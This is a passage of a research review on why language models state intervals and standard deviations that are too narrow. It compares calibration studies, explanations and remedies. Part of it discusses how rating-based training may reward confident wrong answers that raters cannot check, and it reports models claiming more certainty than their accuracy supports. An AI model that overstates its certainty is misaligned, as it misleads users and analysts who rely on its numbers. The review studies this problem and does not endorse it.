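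Coverage can be compared safely only between models that answered the same questions in the same study. Claude Opus 4.5 had better coverage than Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same test, at least for the questions both answered. But GPT-4o's 49% coverage in one study doesn't show that it was more careful than Opus, which had 42.6% in another. A correlation must lie between −1 and 1, which limits how far an estimate can miss, while a salary has no such limit. Studies also ask for intervals at different confidence levels, and 65% coverage is worse for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval.

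The table also can't show whether newer models state their uncertainty better, because the tasks differed. On Fermi questions with answers rounded to powers of ten, the 99% intervals of small models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaged 65% coverage. On population questions given without examples, Haiku 4.5's 95% intervals covered 9.5% of the answers. On solubility questions given with 976 examples, Haiku 5.5's errors were 0.95 times its stated standard deviations. Measuring progress would require giving old and new models the same questions in the same words.

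Logarithmic scores from different studies are even less comparable. GPT-4o averaged 4.10 nats on correlations, while Hobor and colleagues report 134 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 498 for Haiku 4.5. Hobor and colleagues scored percentages with a binomial formula instead of the density of a stated distribution, so their scores can't be used to tell whether the Claude models were more overconfident than GPT-4o.

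### Width alone does not reveal the cause

None of these studies shows why the intervals are narrow. Epstein and colleagues propose that a model overlooks the tails of its own distribution, but their coverage figures don't test that explanation against others. The intervals could miss just as often because the model misread the request, wrote a number out of habit or had less knowledge than it appeared to.

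The wording of the prompts may help explain why the studies got different results. Hobor and colleagues say they wanted credible intervals, which express belief about the true value, but their sample prompt asks for "a 95% confidence interval". In statistics, that phrase normally refers to an interval calculated from a sample, whose width depends on sampling variability. For a share of 10% in a group of 500 people, such an interval extends only 2.6 percentage points either side. A model that took the phrase literally would give a narrow interval even if it knew little about the group. Renda and colleagues told the models to describe their uncertainty about the average, not the variation between individuals, and some of the spreads they got were too wide. Busch and colleagues gave the most explicit definition and got nearly correct spreads on solubility. But the three studies also used different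 models, questions and background information in the prompt, and any of these could have produced the difference.

The intervals were too narrow even for Fermi questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania's area is fixed, and nobody estimates the number of pennies from a random sample, so there is no standard error for a model to report. A model might still have learned from statistical writing to put narrow intervals around its estimates, but at least some of the overconfidence must come from something other than reporting how much a number varies from sample to sample.

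## Other explanations for narrow intervals

The narrow intervals on Fermi questions need an explanation other than sampling variability. A model might use only part of its distribution, or copy the small, round error figures that are common in published text. Training with human ratings might reward confident answers. The model might also settle on one interpretation of the question and ignore the others when it states its spread. These explanations make different predictions, but most of the relevant experiments had another purpose and only partly distinguish between them.

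### A slice of the distribution

Epstein and colleagues call their explanation the perception tunnel. They assume that a model has inferred a full probability distribution F for the answer but uses only a slice of F on each request, as if the slice were the whole distribution. The slice contains a fixed share β of the probability, and its position varies at random between requests.

Suppose F for the number of pennies, measured in powers of ten, is normal with mean 13 and standard deviation 1. A 90% interval from the whole of F runs from 11.4 to 14.6. If β is 0.65, a slice from the middle of F gives an interval from 12.2 to 13.8, one from the lower end gives 11.2 to 13.3, and one from the upper end gives 12.7 to 14.8. Each of these three intervals is at most two thirds as wide as it should be.

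The coverage follows from how the model forms the interval. For a nominal level of 1 − α, it cuts off a share α/2 of the slice at each end. The slice holds only β of F's probability, so each cut removes αβ/2 of it, and the interval contains

β − 2 × αβ/2 = β(1 − α)

If the true values behave like draws from F, this is also the coverage. (One line in the paper's appendix gives (1 − α)/β instead, which must be a mistake, because at β = 0.65 it produces a probability above 1.) Coverage can never exceed β, because asking for more certainty only adds back the trimmed ends of the slice. For the slice from the middle of F, asking for 99% instead of 90% widens the interval by only 0.2 powers of ten.

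The table compares this prediction with GPT-4o-mini's coverage and with two simpler explanations. In the first, the model states normal intervals 0.55 times as wide as they should be, which matches its coverage at the 90% level. In the second, it writes the same interval regardless of the confidence level in the prompt.

| Nominal level | GPT-4o-mini | Slice with β = 0.65 | Constant factor of 0.55 | Same interval every time |
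|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | not in the test | 33% | 29% | 62% |
| 90% | 63% | 59% | 63% | 62% |
| 95% | 59% | 62% | 71% | 62% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 84% | 62% |

A constant factor doesn't fit the results, because it predicts that 99% intervals would cover 84% of the answers, far more than they did. The results fit both the tunnel explanation, in which the model works from only a slice of the possibilities, and the explanation that the model ignores the requested level. The tunnel explanation predicts that coverage rises six points between the 90% and 99% levels. The observed rise was one point, but chance can move each figure by about four. Asking for 50% intervals would distinguish the two explanations much better. Those intervals should cover about a third of the answers if the model works from a slice, and about 62% if it ignores the requested level.

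The answer format may also have kept the intervals from widening much at higher confidence levels. Epstein and colleagues required both ends of the interval to be whole powers of ten. If a model's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.5 powers of ten, its intervals should extend 0.8 powers of ten either side of the estimate at the 90% level, 1.0 at 95% and 1.3 at 99%, but all three round to 1. They also told the models to give a single power of ten as both ends if it held enough of the probability. Repeating the test with decimal exponents would show how much rounding contributed.

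### Does the slice move?

The tunnel explains the missing coverage only if F is correct, and the interval scores give some reason to doubt that it is. GPT-4o-mini's average score at the 99% level was 238. If F is normal and β = 0.65, truncation alone produces a score that high only if the model's intervals span about eleven powers of ten on average. If they were much narrower, the misses were too large to come from truncating a correct distribution, and F itself was off centre or too narrow. This argument is weaker if F has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

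Because the slice moves at random, repeated answers should also shift. In the pennies example, after rounding to whole powers, one request might return 11 to 13 and the next 13 to 15. Gong and Castro Fernandez's test with meaningless column names is evidence against this for GPT-4o. The range of possible correlations between two unknown columns is wide, so estimates from randomly placed slices should fall on both sides of zero, but GPT-4o estimated exactly zero for all 50 pairs. Similarly, in Zou and Liu's test without feature names, Claude Opus 4.7 returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on every draw.

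The standard deviation of a slice would also vary with the width of F. For a normal F and β = 0.65, it is between 0.51 and 0.68 times that of F, depending on where the slice falls. Under this explanation, GPT-4o should therefore state a larger standard deviation when it is more uncertain, but it wrote 0.1 for most pairs of columns, and did so even more often when the column names were meaningless.

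One result supports the idea that models have learned more about the tails than their written intervals show. Epstein and colleagues built intervals from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities, and these contained the correct answer far more often than the intervals in the model's replies. Some of the narrowness must therefore arise when the model turns what it has learned into two written numbers. The random slice is one possible explanation, and a tendency to write narrow intervals is another.

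### Copying what texts usually print

Estimates in scientific papers usually come with a standard error or a confidence interval, so a model could learn to put a small number after an estimate without assuming any sample size. In that case, GPT-4o would have given 0.1 because similarly small numbers usually follow estimates in such papers, regardless of what those numbers measured.

People also prefer round numbers. Ulmer and colleagues review linguistic research in which speakers say 50 when they mean 47, and listeners understand the figure as approximate. Saying 52 implies precision, so saying it when the value is 50 can seem misleading. Speakers also choose round numbers to show that they don't know the exact value. An analyst who enters a model's 0.1 into a formula loses that signal, because the formula treats it as exactly 0.1.

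Xiong and colleagues suggest that the language models they tested may have given high, round confidence percentages because they were imitating people. People do talk about confidence in much the same way, but the study did not trace the percentages to any training text. A rounding habit could also explain why the percentages were round, but not why they were so high.

Imitation accounts for some results that the sampling explanation can't. For example, when Zou and Liu asked Claude Opus 4.7 for a prior, it gave the conventional standard deviation of 1. GPT-4o was asked for the uncertainty of a correlation, which is usually reported with a small standard error. Both models may have written what normally follows such a request.

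This explanation can be made to fit almost any number after the fact, but researchers could test it by first counting which spreads appear beside a given kind of estimate in a large body of text, then checking whether models reproduce them. They could also describe the same quantity in the styles of two fields with different conventions, keeping the facts the same. If the stated spread changed with the style, the model would be copying a convention.

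### Narrow intervals from people

People also state intervals that are too narrow, which psychologists call overprecision, so a model that imitates people could learn this fault along with their rounding. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) reports that the ranges people consider 100% certain often contain only about 40% of the true values. The paper's explanation, the naive sampling model, is that people recall a few similar cases and treat them as though they were the whole population.

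Someone who doesn't know the population of Burma might recall that it is in Asia and think of a few other Asian countries. For a 100% interval, they would give the range from the smallest population they recalled to the largest. If they recalled three countries, this range will contain Burma's population only about half the time. Burma and the three recalled countries make four, and if they are alike apart from chance, each is equally likely to be the largest or the smallest. Burma therefore has a one in four chance of lying above the range and a one in four chance of lying below it. With n recalled countries, the coverage is

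(n − 1)/(n + 1)

which is 60% for four countries and 75% for seven. The observed 40% would correspond to between two and three recalled cases.

Narrower intervals also contain the true value too rarely. When Hansson and colleagues simulated a 50% interval based on four cases, its coverage was 34%. Four cases usually vary less than the whole population, which alone would reduce coverage to 39%. The rest of the shortfall arises because their average tends to differ from the population's.

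According to the naive sampling model, overconfidence should also depend on how the question is asked. If someone else supplies an interval for a country's population, a person can recall a few countries and report what share of their populations fall inside it. That share is a nearly unbiased estimate even when the sample is small. To test this, Hansson and colleagues had 20 students write intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries, and another 20 judge how likely those same intervals were to be right. Overconfidence was extreme in the first group and practically disappeared in the second, as they had predicted.

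Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007), in *The naïve intuitive statistician*, developed the account into a general theory of intuitive confidence intervals. Its central claim is that people accurately describe the cases they have in mind but don't correct for having so few. In *Man as a naïve intuitive statistician*, a report on his research between 2007 and 2012, Juslin adds that people seem to store little about a distribution except perhaps its centre. When they need its other properties, they reconstruct them from as many examples as working memory can hold. The theory correctly predicted that working memory capacity and overconfidence are related. Four experiments by Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) also supported the theory, in part because participants sometimes guessed values that they demonstrably knew to be the least likely.

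"Sampling" means something different in this theory than in the explanation of GPT-4o's 0.1. A person who recalls four Asian countries to judge the uncertainty about Burma is right to use how much countries differ, but calculates it from too few cases. Someone who reports a standard error uses the wrong kind of spread.

People mix up these kinds of spread when they read results. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomized experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants saw the same findings with the uncertainty of the average, the variation between individual outcomes, or both. Those who saw only the uncertainty of the average could greatly overestimate the effect of a treatment. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman made the same comparison in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty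 Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (2020), using 95% confidence intervals and 95% prediction intervals, which show where individual outcomes should fall.

In the survey of 100 adults' heights, a reader who made this mistake would think the range of heights was ten times narrower than it is. Zhang and colleagues write that charts usually show only the uncertainty of the average, which supports the idea that a model trained on scientific text mostly sees standard errors. However, their participants interpreted charts and did not have to state how little they knew about something.

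None of these experiments involved a language model. People's reliance on a handful of remembered cases isn't evidence that a model does the same, because training adjusts billions of numerical parameters and doesn't leave the model with a short list of countries to consult. The human studies do suggest an experiment in which a model writes intervals in one set of conversations and, in another, rates the probability that each interval contains the answer. If the ratings were close to the share of intervals that actually contained the answer, the problem would lie in how the model produces intervals. If the model rated its 99% intervals as 99% certain when they contained only 65% of the answers, it would not be behaving like the people in these studies.

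### Training after pretraining

After pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text, developers train it on examples of requests and suitable replies (instruction tuning). They may also have people compare replies, then reward the model for producing the kind that raters prefer. Both stages change the style of the answers, and either could change how much uncertainty the model states.

Raters' preference for confident answers is a plausible cause of overconfidence because raters often can't tell whether an answer is right. Ulmer and colleagues cite psychological studies in which confident speakers seemed persuasive at first but lost credibility once they proved wrong. A rater who scores a reply to a Fermi question may never learn the true answer, so a confident wrong reply can keep its credibility. If raters reward the more confident of two wrong replies, training will favour confidence.

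Training for reasoning may not reward a model for stating an accurate spread. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* that developers typically train reasoning models on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers software can check. If the check accepts only the correct final answer, the model gets no credit for describing its uncertainty accurately. This wouldn't necessarily make stated spreads narrower, but it wouldn't correct a tendency toward narrow spreads learned in pretraining.

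Ulmer and colleagues name both training data and alignment for helpfulness as sources of overconfidence, in a survey that doesn't isolate the effect of either. The survey opens with a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. It had already been through every stage of training, so these figures can't show which stage made it overconfident.

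Some evidence about percentages suggests the opposite. According to work cited in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, stated confidence could be better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained with human feedback. But that work compares two measures from the same model, so it doesn't show how training changed stated confidence. Training could have made the token probabilities less well calibrated and left stated confidence unchanged, or it could have raised stated confidence, which was still better calibrated than the token probabilities.

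Even if preference training were proven to affect the percentages models state, the effect might not extend to standard deviations. A rater can see at once that "95% sure" is more confident than "60% sure", but may not react to a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.3. Models that had preference training also sometimes gave spreads that were too wide. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for three of four regression problems without feature names, and the models that Renda and colleagues tested did so for salaries. So if preference training narrows numerical spreads, it doesn't narrow them in every case.

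The cleanest test would compare the pretrained and finished versions of an open model for which both are available. A pretrained model needs the question written as text to continue, such as a table with an empty cell beside the estimate, so the finished model should receive the same text. If both versions wrote 0.1, pretraining would be enough to explain the default, but if only the finished version did, the later training would be responsible.

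### Settling on one account of the question

When a model isn't told which country a table of weather stations comes from, it may assume the United States and give the spread that would be right for that country. If the true correlation is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the country, and the sampling standard deviation is 0.1, such a model states 0.1 instead of the full 0.32. A model that reports only sampling variability would also state 0.1, because both omit the variation between possible true values. The size of the stated spread therefore can't distinguish the two explanations.

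Epstein and colleagues describe a related mechanism, in which the model's own reasoning narrows its answer. They measure it with entropy, which expresses how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a question X, a written chain of reasoning R and an answer Y, they define

tunnel index = H(Y | X) − E[H(Y | X, R)]

The index is the entropy of the answer before the model reasons, minus the average entropy after it has written a chain of reasoning. Suppose half of all chains lead to 10³ and the other half to 10⁵. The entropy is 1 bit before the reasoning and zero after it, so the index is 1 bit. If the model then reports only what its finished chain implies, it will leave out the other answer.

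If the first term averages over all the chains the model might write, the index can't be negative, because learning R can't increase the entropy of Y on average. A positive index therefore doesn't show that the written interval is too narrow. A model could reason through both answers and then write an interval from 10³ to 10⁵. That interval would state the uncertainty correctly even though every token in it was nearly certain. Epstein and colleagues assert that the narrowing raises the model's apparent confidence, and that it is stronger when the software picks tokens with less randomness, but they don't test either claim.

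GPT-4o can adopt a different account of how two variables are related when the prompt provides one. For each of 84 pairs of columns, Gong and Castro Fernandez had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a fictional context that would plausibly reverse the usual correlation. GPT-4o predicted the reversed sign for 80 of them. In the context for one of the four failures, powerful car engines tend to explode, so their drivers accelerate cautiously. GPT-4o reasoned that more horsepower would mean longer acceleration times, but still predicted the usual negative correlation.

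Kamath and colleagues come closest to testing directly whether alternatives affect a stated judgement. They split each of 105 items from COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning, into two pairs of statements. For each of the 210 pairs, such as "There was an accident on the highway" and "Traffic was worse than usual", 25 to 30 people rated how likely the second statement was given the first, on a scale from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rated every pair 30 times.

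The models agreed with people on the very likely and very unlikely pairs, but rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale. GPT-5 avoided the middle least. Yet 90 of the 100 chains of reasoning that Kamath and colleagues read explicitly considered other possibilities. In one pair, the first statement was that a bike tire was flat and the second was that its owner pumped air into it. Kimi K2 noted that the owner might instead replace the tube or take the bike to a shop.

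This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which a model never thinks of an alternative. Alternatives may come up in the reasoning but have too little influence on the number. In support of this reading, Gemini 3 wrote longer reasoning for pairs on which people disagreed more (rank correlation 0.50), so its reasoning responded to the difficulty even though its ratings seldom did. However, Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its rating.

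Repeated ratings also varied much less than different people's ratings did, and Gemini 3's varied less on every pair. A model that chose one account at random on each run would give more varied ratings. If commitment is the cause, the models must settle on much the same account each time. Similarly, Zou and Liu found in their regressions that errors from paraphrased prompts were as strongly correlated as errors from repeating one prompt. Rewording the prompt evidently did little to change how the models approached the problem.

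The experiment with statement pairs has two limits as a test of numerical spreads. It used other people's opinions as the standard of comparison, and nobody knows the correct probability that an accident makes traffic worse. It also measured probabilities, which can be extreme for reasons unrelated to a standard deviation. A closer test would ask the model for the weather-station correlation in each of many countries, then compare the spread of those estimates with the standard deviation it states when the prompt names no country. If the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 but the stated standard deviation stayed at 0.1, the model would be leaving out differences between countries that it could produce when asked.

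### Explanations that can hold together

Several of these explanations are compatible. Pretraining could produce a small default standard deviation, which later training could leave in place or reinforce. Once a model has settled on one value for the true correlation, the only uncertainty left is sampling variability, so commitment to one account could explain why the model gives a sampling error as its standard deviation. The model could also settle on the most familiar account and copy the number that usually accompanies it, which would combine commitment with imitation.

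The tunnel explanation is harder to combine with a fixed default, because a model can't both calculate the ends of an interval from a random slice and write the same number regardless of the question. Each explanation could still be right for a different task, with a default for correlations and a slice for powers of ten. The evidence for the slice is weaker, because a default interval or a rounded answer would also produce GPT-4o-mini's flat coverage.

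These results would help to separate the explanations:

| Result | Supports | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals shift widely when the same prompt is repeated | A randomly placed slice | A fixed default |
| Coverage falls to about a third when the prompt asks for 50% | A slice with β = 0.65, or intervals too narrow by a constant factor | Ignoring the requested level |
| A pretrained model states wider spreads than its finished version | An effect of later training | Imitation of text as the whole cause |
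| The spread changes with the style of the text while the facts stay the same | Imitation | A slice of a fixed distribution |
| Coverage becomes correct once the prompt supplies the missing context, and the intervals are no wider | Commitment to one account | A slice |

The last result would be especially informative. If a model gives the right spread for the country it has assumed, naming the country should move its estimate closer to the truth and bring its 95% intervals to about 95% coverage. If the model draws on only 65% of its distribution, its 95% intervals would cover about 62% even with the country named.

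## Changing the question, the reasoning or the training

An analyst can try to widen a model's intervals without knowing why they are narrow. Rewording the request or changing the answer format takes almost no effort, and a longer chain of reasoning takes only more computing time. Retraining the model is expensive, but it's the only one of these remedies that could reward a model for stating the right spread.

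### Defining the spread by its use

The request that Gong and Castro Fernandez gave GPT-4o could have referred to several kinds of spread. Busch and colleagues specified that the measured value should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction about 68% of the time. A standard error doesn't meet this definition whenever the model is unsure of the true value, so a model that follows the definition can't report sampling variability alone.

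A request about the weather stations could also name the target, the missing context and the sources of doubt:

> A table lists weather stations with their altitude and annual rainfall. Estimate the Pearson correlation between the two columns, which I will calculate from all the rows. You do not know the country, the years covered or the number of rows. Before answering, consider how much this correlation differs between countries, how far a small table can depart from the pattern in its region, and how reliable your knowledge of such places is. Then give your estimate and a spread s. Over many requests like this one, the calculated correlation should fall within s of your estimate about 68% of the time and within 2s about 95%.

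The target is the correlation in this table, so the answer should include sampling variability, but only as one part. With the figures used earlier for the weather stations, s should be about 0.32. The list of unknowns is meant to stop the model from assuming one country. The 95% condition matters because a forecaster can meet the 68% condition and still have errors that are far too large in the remaining cases.

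No published test seems to compare such wording with the plain request on the same model and questions. Busch and colleagues gave every model the same definition. Renda and colleagues explained the spread at greater length, but did so in all the formats they compared. They also warned the models not to report how much individuals differ, but that is a different mistake, which would usually make the spread too wide. They told the models that uncertainty might be smaller "if prior studies have large samples", which could steer a model towards a standard error.

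In the closest experiment, Lei and Cooper (2026, *Elicitation Matters*) tested whether a warning changes how widely a model's answers scatter. In one task, the model saw two points on a curve of a stated type, such as a bell curve, and predicted the curve's height elsewhere. Many curves of that type pass through the same two points, and some prompts warned the model of this. Other prompts were neutral or contained an unrelated warning. The relevant warning widened the spread of answers, mainly where the possible curves differed most. The unrelated warning had little effect, so the wider spread didn't come merely from adding a cautious sentence.

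Lei and Cooper also ranked locations by how much the possible curves varied there, and compared this with a ranking by the model's uncertainty. Under neutral prompts the rank correlation was often weak or even negative, meaning that the model was no more uncertain where the possible curves varied more. The warning improved the correlation when the model predicted each location in a separate request. It helped much less when the model predicted all of them in one reply, where each number depends on the numbers already written. An analyst who wants spreads for twenty correlations may therefore do better to request each one separately.

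This is encouraging evidence that a warning about missing information can affect a model's numbers. But Lei and Cooper measured uncertainty from token probabilities and repeated answers, without asking the models to state it. A model could vary its answers more widely and still state a standard deviation of 0.1. They also found that a wrong description of the curve's type made predictions less accurate, so an analyst should leave the country unnamed rather than guess it.

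A direct test would need a similar control. Researchers could ask the same questions in four ways: with the plain request, with the definition by use, with the definition plus the sources of doubt, and with the plain request plus an unrelated warning of equal length. The questions should include some that the model can answer almost exactly. If the longer request widened the spread equally on easy and hard questions, it would have made the model more cautious but no better at recognising its errors.

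### Percentiles in place of a standard deviation

Asking for percentiles avoids the term "standard deviation". Renda and colleagues asked models for five values that the truth had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. An analyst can convert these to a standard deviation if the distribution is roughly normal, because the 5th and 95th percentiles are then 3.29 standard deviations apart. If these are 0.05 and 0.85 for the weather stations, the standard deviation is 0.80/3.29, or 0.24. The 25th and 75th percentiles should be 1.35 standard deviations apart, so values of 0.35 and 0.65 imply 0.22, which is close enough to treat the distribution as roughly normal. A much smaller value from the inner pair would mean that the percentiles imply a higher chance of large misses than a normal distribution would, which a mean and a standard deviation can't express.

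Renda and colleagues compared the percentile format with two others on GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini. In the "direct" format, the model gave the parameters for a given type of distribution, after proposing at least three candidate pairs of parameters and working out the 68% and 95% intervals for each. In the "mean–variance" format, it gave a type of distribution, a best guess and a standard deviation. GPT-4o was best calibrated with percentiles and o4-mini with the direct format. Accuracy hardly changed. Renda and colleagues plot the differences without stating their size and describe the overall improvement as modest.

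In both cases the best format was the one that produced the widest spreads. The formats may have helped only by widening the spreads, since almost anything that does this improves an overconfident model's calibration. Renda and colleagues describe the models as reasonably well calibrated on the Glassdoor salaries, compared with forecasts based on five records, so further widening could make calibration worse there. The better format also depended on the model, so the result gives no general reason to prefer percentiles.

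### Listing several answers with probabilities

In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) asked models to list every possible answer to a question and give each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. For open-ended questions, the list had to include "None of the above" to cover answers the model hadn't listed. The model's final answer was the one with the highest probability.

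Wang and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers given with similar confidence. When GPT-4.1 stated a single confidence, its error was 0.263 on multiple-choice questions and 0.277 on open-ended ones. With the full list, the errors fell to 0.136 and 0.100, and accuracy barely changed. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the error on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.425 to 0.202.

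Some of the gain came simply from making the probabilities add up to 1. When Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement, GPT-4.1's error on multiple choice rose to 0.223. Rescaling the same probabilities afterwards to add up to 1 reduced the error to 0.109, lower than when the model had to make them add up itself. On open-ended questions, though, rescaling made GPT-4.1's confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right.

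An analyst could adapt the format to a correlation by dividing its range into bins. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for altitude and rainfall:

| Correlation between | Probability |
|---|---|
| −1.0 and −0.6 | 0% |
| −0.6 and −0.2 | 5% |
| −0.2 and 0.2 | 15% |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.6 and 1.0 | 30% |

If the probability is spread evenly within each bin, the mean is 0.42 and the standard deviation is 0.34. The model never has to write a standard deviation, so it has less opportunity to copy a customary one. It must also assign a probability to the unlikely ranges, even if that probability is zero. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites some support for the adaptation from research on people, a study in which those who assigned probabilities to every interval across the whole range of values were less overprecise. Wang and colleagues tested only questions with separate right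 and wrong answers, so their results don't show that bins would give a model's numerical estimates the right width.

Results for other lists are mixed. In earlier work that Jhang reviews, asking GPT-4 for four candidate answers with probabilities reduced its calibration error on two sets of questions but increased it on a third, TriviaQA. Qwen3-4B was less well calibrated with Wang and colleagues' full list than with a single confidence on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult mathematics problems. A list can't help much when the model doesn't generate the right answer.

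Jhang (2026), in the November preprint *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that one part of this format, the request for weights, can make answers worse. Jhang asked for five probability estimates, with or without a weight for each. Some problems gave a base rate and the accuracy of a test, so that Bayes' rule determined the correct probability. Others presented the same facts in different ways. Requesting weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points on the Bayesian problems and by 2.05 on the others. It also widened the gap between answers to different framings of the same facts by 3.88 points.

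The model must have written worse estimates when it also had to supply weights, because the weighting itself made little difference. When Jhang compared the weighted average of five such estimates with their plain average, the errors differed by less than 0.07 points. These problems can be solved with a short calculation, and asking the model to work through the arithmetic gave the best results. A correlation in an unseen table can't be calculated this way, so asking for weights may not make those estimates worse.

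In *Hearsay or Fact?*, asking for five weighted estimates reduced the share of extreme answers in all 15 model configurations, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. The questions had no known correct probabilities, so the less extreme answers may not be more accurate. In a smaller test on two OpenAI models, leaving out the weights halved the spread among the five estimates. That spread is therefore not a reliable measure of a model's uncertainty, since it changed with the prompt while the model stayed the same.

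### Longer reasoning

Hobor and colleagues found little benefit from more reasoning. Across the reasoning models, intervals became wider relative to the estimate as effort increased (p = 0.001), but coverage did not change significantly (p = 0.25). The other studies of numerical estimates found similar results. Renda and colleagues report that reasoning effort had little effect. Busch and colleagues raised effort from low to high on the three datasets that their models had not memorised, and the root-mean-square error changed by between −0.12 and +0.06, with no consistent direction.

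The wider intervals didn't contain more of the true values, possibly because the widening was too small to matter. If the errors are normal and the intervals cover 20% of the true values, making every interval a fifth wider raises coverage only to 24%. The models also answered different questions at different settings. DeepSeek-Reasoner, for example, answered few questions at low effort, and Hobor and colleagues believe that those few were easier. Harder questions at high effort could have hidden some improvement in coverage.

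GPT-5.2 was the one model whose estimates clearly improved with more reasoning. Its median error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium effort, then barely changed at high effort. For most of the other models, extra reasoning couldn't make up for missing knowledge.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They gave DeepSeek R1-32B, an open reasoning model, 270 questions on facts and mathematics and asked it to state its confidence in each answer as a percentage. They controlled the length of its reasoning by cutting it off at a fixed budget and, if the model stopped early, appending the word "Wait" to make it continue.

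They measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence is uninformative, and 1 means perfect separation. The area was 0.56 without reasoning, 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, and 0.88 with longer reasoning.

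For mathematics, some of this improvement probably came from solving the problem. Reasoning hardly helped the model answer factual questions, but it still made the model better at recognising its mistakes. About 200 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy only from 51% to 53%, but the area rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

Podolak and Verma think that this happens because reasoning puts competing answers in the text, where the model can take them into account. They had GPT-4o-mini read only the chain of reasoning and assign probabilities to the answers it mentioned. With the longest chains, the uncertainty calculated from these probabilities identified wrong answers about as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did (0.84 and 0.85). They conclude that the model has no hidden measure of confidence to read out. That seems too strong, since Piskorz and colleagues could predict the scatter of a model's answers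 from its internal activations, which suggests that a network may contain information about its uncertainty that the number it writes doesn't reflect.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Coverage depends on the width of the intervals, while the area under the ROC curve depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving every percentage would leave the area unchanged. DeepSeek was still overconfident after reasoning had improved the order. Its average confidence was about 95% on right answers and about 80% on wrong ones. Overall, that is roughly 89%, about 26 points above its 63% accuracy, even though the prompt included an instruction to try not to overestimate its confidence.

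The tasks differ too. A model asked where Charles Babbage was born can produce a short list of candidates, Cambridge and London, which shows that its answer is uncertain. The share of Germans who are extremely conscientious has no such list, and reasoning may lead to one plausible figure without revealing how far off it could be. Hobor and colleagues also cite research by Lacombe and others in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident, so the benefit isn't guaranteed even for confidence percentages.

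The closest equivalent to Podolak and Verma's measure for numerical estimates is the rank correlation between stated spread and error. Researchers could make a model reason longer about a set of numerical questions and report this correlation alongside coverage. They might find that longer reasoning helps identify which estimates to distrust, even if the intervals stay too narrow.

### Web search

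Access to search made the models' estimates worse overall in a small experiment by Hobor and colleagues (p = 0.009), although a search could in principle supply the missing knowledge. Estimates with search were closer to the truth than those without it on only 39.8% of the questions. The experiment used 25 questions from each of their four sources, at low reasoning effort, and let the models decide when to search, up to five times per question. The methods section lists six models with search access, but the results describe four.

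The effect depended on the model. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet and by 77% for Gemini Pro, but didn't change significantly for Gemini Flash. For GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four at this effort level, it fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but this was on only 32 questions and could be due to chance.

Search may have done poorly because the statistics in the questions don't appear word for word in published sources. A model searching for the share of one narrow group with a health condition could easily find the figure for all adults, and adopting it would replace a reasonable estimate with the answer to a different question. Search did worst on the NHANES health questions, where it improved only 25% of the estimates, and came closest to improving half of them on national health statistics, at 47%. It would probably do better on published figures.

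The experiment compared errors but not coverage, so it doesn't show whether the intervals became better calibrated. A precise figure from a web page might well lead a model to narrow its interval. An analyst who allows searching should ask the model to state how the group in the source differs from the group in the question, and to account for that difference in the spread.

### Rewarding the honest answer

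In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Wang and colleagues used a reward from earlier work by Damani and others that depends on the stated confidence as well as on whether the answer is correct:

r = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81.

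Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct. The average of y is p. The average penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which simplifies to (c − p)² + p − p². Subtracting it from p gives

average reward = p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero when c equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so for any given answer the model gets the most reward by setting c to p. The first term grows with p, so the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It can't gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it.

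Wang and colleagues trained small models with this reward and gave a flat −1 to any list of probabilities that didn't add up to 1. The table shows the calibration error of Qwen3-4B before and after training:

| Format | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended, before | Open-ended, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence | 0.425 | 0.318 | 0.630 | 0.254 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.393 | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.153 |
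| All answers with probabilities | 0.202 | 0.180 | 0.331 | 0.093 |

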